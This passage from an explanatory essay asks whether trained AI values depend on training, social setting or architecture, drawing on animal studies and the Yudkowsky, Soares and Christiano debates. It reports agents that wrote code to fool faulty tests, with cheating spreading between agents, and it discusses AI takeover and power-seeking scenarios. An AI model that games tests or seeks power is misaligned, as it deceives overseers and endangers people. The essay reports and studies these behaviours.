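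Companies' ordinary training also affects what a model emphasises. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that after Llama was trained to follow instructions, the internal features most closely matched to moral concepts shifted from fairness and loyalty to care and sanctity. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports systematic differences between developers in how their models weigh such concerns. These differences are consistent with an effect of later training, though developers also vary other things.

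### New answers without new training

A model's answers about its values can change a great deal even when it learns nothing new. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) worked with three small models that normally rated their own minds low. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing that the model is conscious, and strengthened it while the model answered. The models' average rating of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 7.04 on a scale from 0 to 10.

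The models' answers to 95 questions from an American social survey also moved closer to people's, most of all on questions about moral values. For example, on belief in life after death, scored from −1 (a firm no) to 1 (a firm yes), the models moved from −0.73 to 0.53, close to people's average of 0.61. Suppressing the internal signal associated with refusing harmful requests had a similar but smaller effect. It did not change the models' ability to reason about other people's beliefs, so a model's beliefs about minds can change without affecting that ability.

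But the intervention moved the models' ratings of chatbots' minds away from people's. People rated chatbots' minds at 2.57 on average. The unaltered models rated them at 2.41, and the altered models at 6.95. The altered models also rated technology at 6.82, animals at 7.54 and humans at 7.11, whereas people distinguish sharply between animals and machines. The intervention may have made the models more likely to agree with statements about minds in general, which would also bring their answers about God and the afterlife closer to people's. Kim and colleagues didn't retrain the models or give them new experiences, so the change is better evidence of how easily survey answers shift than of how values form.

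### Cheating that spreads between agents

Social setting can have an even larger effect on conduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. The agents got programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit honest code anyway, report the fault, or break their instructions by writing code to fool the test.

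When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether it had been accepted. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even with an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

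Cheating spread even when the cheats were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents where no work was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but the number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning and to 2 after a second warning.

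The models' learned numbers stayed fixed in all these experiments, so no agent learned a new value in the way Betley's model might have. Agents may have cheated because seeing a cheat accepted convinced them that cheating was permitted, and many gave this as their reason. The record also showed them how to cheat, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats. On either explanation, the agents' beliefs or abilities changed, and their underlying preferences may have stayed the same. One of those preferences could be a tendency to go along with the group.

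Training still mattered, because models responded very differently to the same record. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in safety training may partly explain the variation, but another team found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. So it is too early to treat honesty under pressure as a fixed trait of one company's models.

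### How long the changes last

Values persist over time, so a large change in one test is weak evidence that values have changed. The evidence is stronger if the change persists in a new task, in a new conversation or after further training. The table shows how well two of the effects persisted. The odds ratios are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Comparison | Result | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
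| Cheating after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with only honest work | 94% and 4% | 376 |
| Cheating on a new problem in the same conversation, after an accepted cheat or an empty record | 70% and 32% | 5.0 |
| The same, but with a fresh agent that has only the first agent's notes | 39% and 32% | 1.4 |
| ANIMA score after animal documents, compared with questions and answers | 76.8% and 40.4% | 4.9 |
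| The same, after 2,500 unrelated training examples | 47.9% and 41.7% | 1.3 |
| The same, after 5,000 unrelated examples | 52.2% and 51.7% | 1.0 |

Both effects started large and mostly disappeared. The odds ratios for cheating and compassion don't share a common scale of importance, so we can't use them to judge whether company matters more than training. But the size of each effect depends heavily on when researchers measure it. Researchers who tested the compassionate model straight after its training would think it had acquired a strong new value, but 5,000 examples later they would find no advantage from the documents.

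Brazilek and Tidmarsh list robustness to later training among their contributions, but these scores don't support that claim. Their other results support it better. The gain in compassion towards humans survived later training on unrelated instructions. Training on example answers reduced compassion towards animals, but training with scores from an AI judge did not. The gap in the table also shrinks partly because unrelated training raised the second model's score, possibly by making it better at answering questions.

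A change that seems to disappear may also persist in situations that researchers haven't tested. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite evidence that training away emergent misalignment can fail outside settings that resemble a chat. Researchers would therefore have to test for lasting values in several kinds of situation and repeat the tests after further training.

### Changing the architecture

No published study seems to have trained a transformer and a recurrent, state-space or diffusion model on the same data and then compared their values. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier words in a text. Recurrent and state-space models carry forward a compressed memory of fixed size. Diffusion models fill in and refine a whole block of text at once, while other language models write one word fragment at a time.

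The closest studies measure something other than values, or compare fairly similar designs. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared two transformers from one laboratory with similar training data. One used its whole network for every word fragment, and the other sent each fragment to a few of 64 specialised parts. The study looked for internal directions that distinguish text about care, fairness, loyalty and three other moral concerns from neutral text. These directions were arranged in much the same way in both models. Random noise disrupted the second model's directions about 2.3 times as easily, but mainly because its internal signals were weaker overall. Representing a moral concern also differs from acting on it, since a model needs to recognise cruelty to write a convincing villain.

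A comparison of architectures that differ more found larger differences. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) measured how well the internal representations of Mamba, a state-space model, matched those of four transformers. On one set of examples, Mamba's match with the transformers at the final layer averaged 0.230, compared with 0.388 among the transformers themselves. The gap was almost zero three quarters of the way through the networks. These representations were not specifically moral, and the models may have had different training data.

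*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) tested the judgement of three diffusion models and three conventional ones, which is a little closer to a test of values. Each model rated answers that people had also compared. The paper scored each model's agreement with people on a scale where 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect agreement.

| Diffusion model | Score | Conventional model | Score |
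|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 0.32 | Gemma 4 26B | 0.30 |
| Mercury 2 | 0.27 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.30 |
| LLaDA 2.1 flash | 0.22 | Nemotron 3 Super | 0.21 |

The two models in each pair differed by at most 0.03, while models from different pairs differed by up to 0.11. The method of generating text therefore seems to matter less here than the other differences between pairs, though standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06 make even the larger gaps uncertain. The top pair best isolates the method of generating text because its two models share an underlying network design. But preferences between answers depend heavily on which answer is more accurate or better written, and are weak evidence of whether a model cares about anyone.

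In a small reinforcement learning test, Mohamed and colleagues gave the same kinds of social preference to agents with and without recurrent memory, all of which had only a partial view of the Cleanup environment. Among agents that used those preferences to guide their learning directly, the ones with memory produced more and shared it more evenly. The researchers tuned the two designs separately, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it shows how architecture can affect social behaviour by changing what an agent is able to do. An agent with memory may share more because it can better keep track of what is going on, rather than because it has a stronger preference for sharing.

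### An experiment to fill the gap

The models for a proper test already exist. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took the design of an existing transformer, Olmo 3, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones. They trained the resulting 7-billion-parameter model on nearly the same data as Olmo 3 and gave it much of the same later training. They compared the two models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and chat, but not on values. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) lists three more pairs. In one, developers converted an existing transformer partway through training. In another, developers trained both models from scratch on the same data recipe, but it is unclear how closely they matched the rest of the training.

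A first step would be to give each pair the questionnaires, dilemmas and economic games that researchers already use on language models, including versions with altered payoffs. The difference between two designs means little on its own, however, because two copies of one design would also differ if they started from different random numbers. If *d* is the distance between two models' value scores, the effect of architecture is

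average *d* between designs − average *d* between copies of one design

with the same training data throughout. Researchers could measure the effect of data in the same way, by training one design on two sets of documents. The two results would then be on the same scale, which none of the existing studies allows.

Repeating the full training of a 7-billion-parameter model several times would be expensive. Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller transformers, recurrent models and hybrids of the two for controlled comparisons. Training many copies of these would be affordable, but such small models might answer moral questions too poorly for the scores to mean much. As a compromise, researchers could repeat only the later training of the larger models, which would show how much chance variation in that stage affects the scores.

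Ability is harder to control. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on a broad knowledge test with 49% less training text, so the two models can't be matched on both training text and ability. After the last stage of post-training, the hybrid scored 13 points higher on a chat test and 13 points lower on a mathematics competition. Some of these differences may come from the software that runs the models, since the hybrid's scores dropped sharply without particular settings. The experiment would need one comparison after equal amounts of training text and another at equal ability, and shard theory's claim that architecture hardly matters applies only to the second.

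The most informative version would then train both designs on the animal documents and test them again after unrelated training. If the documents had equal and equally lasting effects on two equally able designs, that would support the shard theorists. If they made one design compassionate and had little effect on the other, that would support Soares's argument. But attention and recurrence are only two ways of building a network that learns to predict human text, so similar values in both would not show what happens in a system whose goals come mainly from rewards.

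## Whether the animal pattern can predict the values of trained AI

Without a direct test of how architecture affects a model's values, people sometimes forecast AI values by comparison with animals. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that AI systems whose inner states differ greatly from ours will typically lack a shared framework for agreeing on values, "any more than humans do with other animals". Written out as an argument, the reasoning runs:

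1. Among animals, values grow less like ours as distance from us grows.
2. Differences in cognitive architecture cause that decline.
3. AI lies further out on the same scale than any animal.
4. So a trained AI will have values very unlike ours.

The trend would also have to continue beyond the most distant animal anyone has tested.

Some people who expect alien AI reason differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend that expectation in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they warn against generic biological analogies in an online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. They argue mostly from how training works, so they could be right even if the argument from animals fails.

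### Do values grow less similar with distance?

The giving test shows no visible decline. Marmosets and magpies fed their neighbours far more readily than chimpanzees and bonobos did. A defender can reply that the test measures how much food animals give, while the premise is about values. A magpie may feed its group for reasons no person would recognise, and a chimpanzee that doesn't use the handle to feed others may still adopt an orphan. If researchers could score motives and include grief, play and loyalty in the comparison, apes might prove closest to us. The phylogenetic signal for giving could also be weak mostly because of measurement error.

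That is a fair reply, but accepting it means accepting that nobody has measured the decline the argument depends on. An octopus's values probably do differ more, since it lives mostly alone and never raises its young. But a sudden drop in similarity somewhere between birds and octopuses, with no gradual decline before it, would be a poor basis for predicting anything about a machine.

### Does architecture cause the decline?

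Even if better tests did find a decline, architecture might not be the cause, because distant species differ from us in many other ways. The best reason to blame architecture is the plausible mechanism Soares proposes in *Niceness is unnatural*, in which empathy is a by-product of modelling others with one's own machinery. But other explanations remain possible, and a small made-up example shows how hard it can be to choose between them.

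The six species below are invented. Similarity to human values runs from 0 to 100.

| Species | Distance from humans | Dependence on others | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 80 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 80 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 75 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| F | 6 | 2 | 40 |

The best straight line through the distances is

similarity = 95 − 10 × distance

and the best straight line through the dependence scores is

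similarity = 25 + 10 × dependence

Both rules are off by 5 points for four of the species and by 10 for the other two, and both account for 85% of the variation. An AI could be placed at distance 9, beyond every animal, and given a dependence of 6, because people supply its electricity and decide whether to retrain it or switch it off. The distance rule would then predict a similarity of 5, while the dependence rule would predict 85.

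The two possible causes are confounded, meaning they rise and fall together in the sample, so we can't tell from the data which one matters. Putting both into one model doesn't help much. The estimated effect of each is about 5 points per unit, but both 95% intervals run from −8 to 18, so either could be irrelevant. A species that breaks the pattern would help more, such as a close relative that lives alone or a distant one that relies heavily on its group. Such cases exist among real animals. Magpies and ravens are equally far from us, but the magpies, which breed cooperatively, gave much more. For giving, then, the evidence from real animals favours way of life over distance.

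The AI would not necessarily score 85, because both rules also extrapolate. The distance rule must be extended from a distance of 6 to 9, and at 10 it would predict an impossible similarity below zero. An S-shaped curve that levels off at 40 fits the six species almost perfectly, though it has more adjustable parameters, and it predicts 40 for an AI at any greater distance.

The dependence rule stays within the range of the animals' scores, but it assumes that dependence works the same way in a machine. A magpie that needs helpers has an evolved interest in their welfare, while an AI that needs electricity may have no interest in the people who supply it beyond the supply. If a very powerful AI ran its own power stations and robots, its dependence score would fall to 0, and even this hopeful rule would predict a similarity of only 25.

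### Is AI further out on the same scale?

Evolutionary distance is undefined for a language model, and architectural distance has no agreed unit. One could still argue that no unit is needed, because an AI would be further from humans than an octopus is on any sensible measure of how a mind is built. *Deep Differences* compares a language model learning from human conversations to a person shut in a box, studying creatures that are more like a jellyfish than like that person.

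It also gives a reason why the difference should matter for kindness. Natural selection had to fit the information for building a human into 3 billion DNA bases, which at two bits each is about 750 megabytes. With so little room, simple solutions were favoured, and building a creature that really is a good friend was simpler than encoding a complete guide to faking it. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every number in the network directly. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of these numbers, which at the usual two bytes each take up about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome. A network that size has room for a vast number of separate habits that look friendly without any underlying friendliness.

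However, the comparison may be between the wrong things. Much of what a person knows about when to be honest is stored in the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections, not in the genome. The brain also has plenty of room to learn when lying is safe, yet many people remain honest when they could get away with a lie. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the genome had already given those people a liking for honesty before they learned the exceptions. That seems right, but it implies that innate reward signals determine whether people stay honest, and developers can choose an AI's reward signals.

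An AI is also unusually close to us in some ways. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, points out that a language model learns concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in its training. Developers can therefore try to aim its motives at honesty, although a model can understand the concept without caring about it. Natural selection could not aim human motives directly at spreading genes, because until recently no human had that concept. An AI may therefore be further from us than a jellyfish in how it is built but nearer than a chimpanzee in the concepts it uses, so a single scale can't capture how similar it is to us.

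### Birds and mammals as repeated evidence

Among the species that have taken the giving test, cooperative breeding probably evolved five times, and all five groups gave a lot. Even if distance doesn't explain generosity, this doesn't show that almost any mind will become generous in the right circumstances, because all five groups are birds or mammals. They care for their young, spend a great deal of energy keeping warm, and live on land among many of the same dangers. They also inherited much the same social brain network and versions of the same hormones, so although magpies may have evolved their generosity separately from marmosets, both lineages built on what they had inherited.

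Shared background of this kind reduces how much each extra case tells us. If *n* cases all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, an average over them is only as reliable as an average over

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. Nobody knows the right correlation for generosity. At 0.5, five origins would be worth 1.7 independent ones, and however many more birds and mammals researchers tested, the total would never exceed 2.

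Birds and mammals are partly independent cases of intelligence evolving. Some people count them as one case because each group made the other's world more demanding, but a crow's rivals are mostly other birds. Octopuses would be a more independent test, because their line split off earlier and they live in the sea, but they lack the parental care that seems to have started generosity in other animals.

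### What natural selection leaves out

Natural selection shaped every animal in these experiments and no AI. Even if the animal evidence is otherwise perfect, it can't show whether the pattern depends on natural selection, because all the animals share that origin.

Natural selection sets an upper and a lower limit on concern for others. Helping tends to last in a species only if it spreads the helper's genes, and a mammal or bird whose young need care will leave no descendants if nobody provides it. A trained AI has neither limit. Developers can reward it for helping strangers however much this harms it, and *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* makes the related point that training can produce aligned behaviour that evolution cannot. Developers can also train a capable system that has never had to care about anything.

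*The Selfish Machine* recounts Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection still applies to AI, because AI development already meets the three conditions set by the biologist Richard Lewontin: variation between individuals, inheritance, and differences in survival that depend on inherited traits. Models differ, each generation builds on the last, and unsuccessful models disappear from the market. In the long run, this could favour ruthless systems. For now, though, engineers choose what the next model inherits, so the process is more like selective breeding.

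Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, has called breeding the better analogy. He thinks people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly within the current range of human abilities, but that the effect might break down far beyond it. A critic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that breeders shape only what they check, which is how they ended up with pugs that struggle to breathe. Dogs' social behavior may be a closer example. People bred dogs that get on well with people, but in Dale's touchscreen experiment pack dogs did not feed each other as wolves did, so selecting animals for how they treat the breeder may do little for how they treat others.

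### Rare accident or common outcome?

Soares and Christiano debated this in 2023. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares argued that wanting all sorts of minds to flourish is a human value, and that an AI would not acquire it by default. Christiano did not dispute the title's claim, but he objected to the impression that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms.

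He defined kindness as spending some share of one's resources on helping weak creatures get what they want, and guessed that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources this way. He read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He argued that the one highly intelligent species we have seen is at least slightly kind, so it is odd to be so confident that the next kind of mind will be a million times less kind. He added that a mind with many unrelated preferences is more likely to have a kind one. If it had a million independent preferences, each with a one in a million chance of being kind, the chance of at least one kind preference would be 63%.

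Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents that made people kind, such as the need to trade favours and brains too weak to keep exact track of kinship. He took the length of the list as a reason to think kindness is rare. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion, because other minds will have their own accidents. Who is right depends on how the accidents combine. If each adds a little kindness, and the ten contributions are similar and independent, the spread relative to the average is about a third of what it would be with one. If kindness requires all ten, and each has an independent 50% chance of occurring, only one mind in 1,024 will be kind.

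Neither of them relied on animal experiments, but the experiments bear on their disagreement. Magpies feed their group mates without religion, moral philosophy or a primate's brain, so feeding others does not require everything on the human list. This slightly favours Christiano. But he was talking about kindness to creatures that can offer nothing in return, and group mates usually can offer something. The best animal evidence for that kind of kindness is probably the bonobos that dropped apples for strangers, but bonobos share many of the accidents of human evolution.

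The two sides also treat evolved aliens differently. Christiano understood Yudkowsky to think that perhaps 5% of alien species would be nice, but almost no AI trained by current methods would be. Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to their book, that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of aliens cared about outsiders. They still consider kindness much more likely in an alien society than in an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict text. Aliens would at least have needed allies, although a species whose colony members are as closely related as ants might cooperate without any general fellow feeling.

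Christiano saw no such gap between evolution and training. He said he had no idea when evolved life would be kind, and he could list reasons for an AI to be kind that were at least as good as those for humans, such as that it imitates kind people, its trainers reward it for treating people well, and everyone around it expects kindness. He did see one serious difference, which was that evolution shaped humans mostly while they were too dim to work out when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas training continues as an AI becomes smarter. But he thought this would remove kindness only if being kind was a disadvantage in training. He could accept that the chance of kindness was 50% or somewhat lower, but not that it was near zero.

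Soares replied that "helping weak creatures get what they want" covers too many things. He said an AI might grant people's wishes and let them destroy themselves, or keep them alive but reshape them to its taste. He doubted that humans were kind in Christiano's sense, since people who met a young alien civilisation would be tempted to teach it friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. Christiano answered that ordinary people who saw that a creature hated their help would try something else. Soares shifted his view slightly, and gave at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI would keep humans alive but warp them.

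Christiano has the stronger argument on this narrow question, because a list of accidents can't justify near certainty unless we know how they combine. But his view is not reassuring. In 2023 he already thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that "most people could die".

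### The 2025 book and its critics

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares predict an AI psychology "almost absolutely different from anything that humans evolved". The economist Robin Hanson quotes this in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He objects that if training or selection tells us almost nothing about what a mind will want later, then we can't trust our own descendants either, since culture and selection will change them too. A commenter on his post compares values to a car engine. Engineers can alter an engine and keep it running, but random changes to the blueprint will ruin it.

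The reply works if people will steer their descendants' values better than developers can steer an AI's. Yudkowsky and Soares could also say that our descendants start from human values while an AI does not. But then the argument depends mostly on how different the starting points are, and the animal evidence can't show how much that difference matters.

Transformer's *Book Review* also objects that the book doesn't convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around when removing them might serve human aims better. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplementary essay *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* suggests that people like nature but would change it if they had enough power, starting with the mosquitoes that kill children and the larvae that eat their hosts alive. An AI that liked having humans around might likewise change us. A participant in the kindness debate made a similar point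 about chickens: someone can loathe factory farming and wish every chicken well, yet think a future without chickens would lack nothing. The survival of monkeys does show that a powerful species can tolerate weaker ones it doesn't need, but not that the weaker ones would be happy with how they were treated.

### If distance fails, are AI values human?

Since distance doesn't predict values, it gives us no reason to conclude either that a trained AI's values will be alien or that it will share ours. A magpie's generosity shows that one bird species evolved a way to be generous, but a language model would have to become generous through a different process.

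A model trained to imitate people may not come to share their values, though imitation is the obvious way it could. *Deep Differences* argues that a model can learn to talk like a loyal friend without becoming one, just as someone can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives a more hopeful account of why AI assistants seem so human, in which training selects and refines one humanlike character from the many that a model learns to portray. But Anthropic leaves open whether the model might also have a source of agency outside that character. If it does, the character could be kind while something else determines how the system acts.

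Carlsmith thinks behaviour gives us some evidence that AI kindness is more than superficial. Simple training methods have produced good behaviour that carries over fairly well to new situations, and he argues that being humanlike is largely a matter of generalising as a person would. Betley's results on insecure code show that bad behaviour can carry over too. Carlsmith complains that many people count strange AI behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. When he wrote in 2025, most of the bad behaviour served goals people could recognise, such as finishing a task or protecting the model's idea of harmlessness. Still, he suspects that current models would look quite alien if we really understood how they make decisions.

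Successfully copying human values into an AI would also create a problem, since people want status and power. A commenter on *Grounding Value Learning* warns that the AI would acquire ambition and the urge to dominate.

Soares's worry that an AI might reason its way out of kindness also came up in the 2023 debate. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suggested that even without any malice, an AI might on reflection see no reason to favour existing people over better ones it could create. Another participant answered that a kind AI would foresee this result and avoid it. Habryka replied that the change need not seem horrifying to the AI, even if it horrified us. Animals can't help settle this, because they don't revise their own motives.

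Finally, a difference in values that hardly matters between equals can matter enormously when one side controls everything. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* imagines an AI that shares every human value except the liking for novelty, and so gives us the same perfect day for ever. A small model makes the role of power clearer. Suppose a good future needs both happiness and novelty, and its value is

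√(happiness × novelty)

where the two amounts are what society spends on each out of a total of 100. The AI spends everything it controls on happiness, and people use what they have left to restore the balance as well as they can.

| Resources the AI controls | Spent on happiness | Spent on novelty | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 30 |
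| 99% | 99 | 1 | 10 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The AI has the same values in every row. When it controls up to half of the resources, people can fully make up for what it neglects, so a test of its behaviour in an ordinary job might find no harm. The result depends on the formula, since nothing would be lost if the two goods were added together. It also depends heavily on whether the AI lacks a value or only gives it little weight. If an AI with full control devoted just 1% of its resources to novelty, it would produce a future worth 10 instead of 0.

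Carlsmith accepts that optimising slightly wrong values with unlimited power would probably be disastrous, but he denies that developers have to build an AI that does this. They could aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or deceive people, whatever kind of world it would prefer. He compares such an AI to a program that recognises cats, which makes mistakes no person would make but is still reliable enough to use. The AI could have fairly strange motives and still be safe, as long as they led it to refuse in every dangerous situation it actually met.

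In an earlier essay, Carlsmith distinguishes sharing someone's values from being nice to them, which he takes to mean giving their preferences some weight in their own right. He imagines neighbours who love filling their garages with paperclips. They obey the law, treat others kindly and leave everyone else's garage alone, so there is little reason to fear them. On that view, similarity to human values is partly the wrong thing to measure, since an ambitious tyrant might do well on a values questionnaire where the paperclip lovers would do badly. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on a smarter-than-human AI's strange motives to keep it from taking power, and he wants any period when we have to do so to be short.
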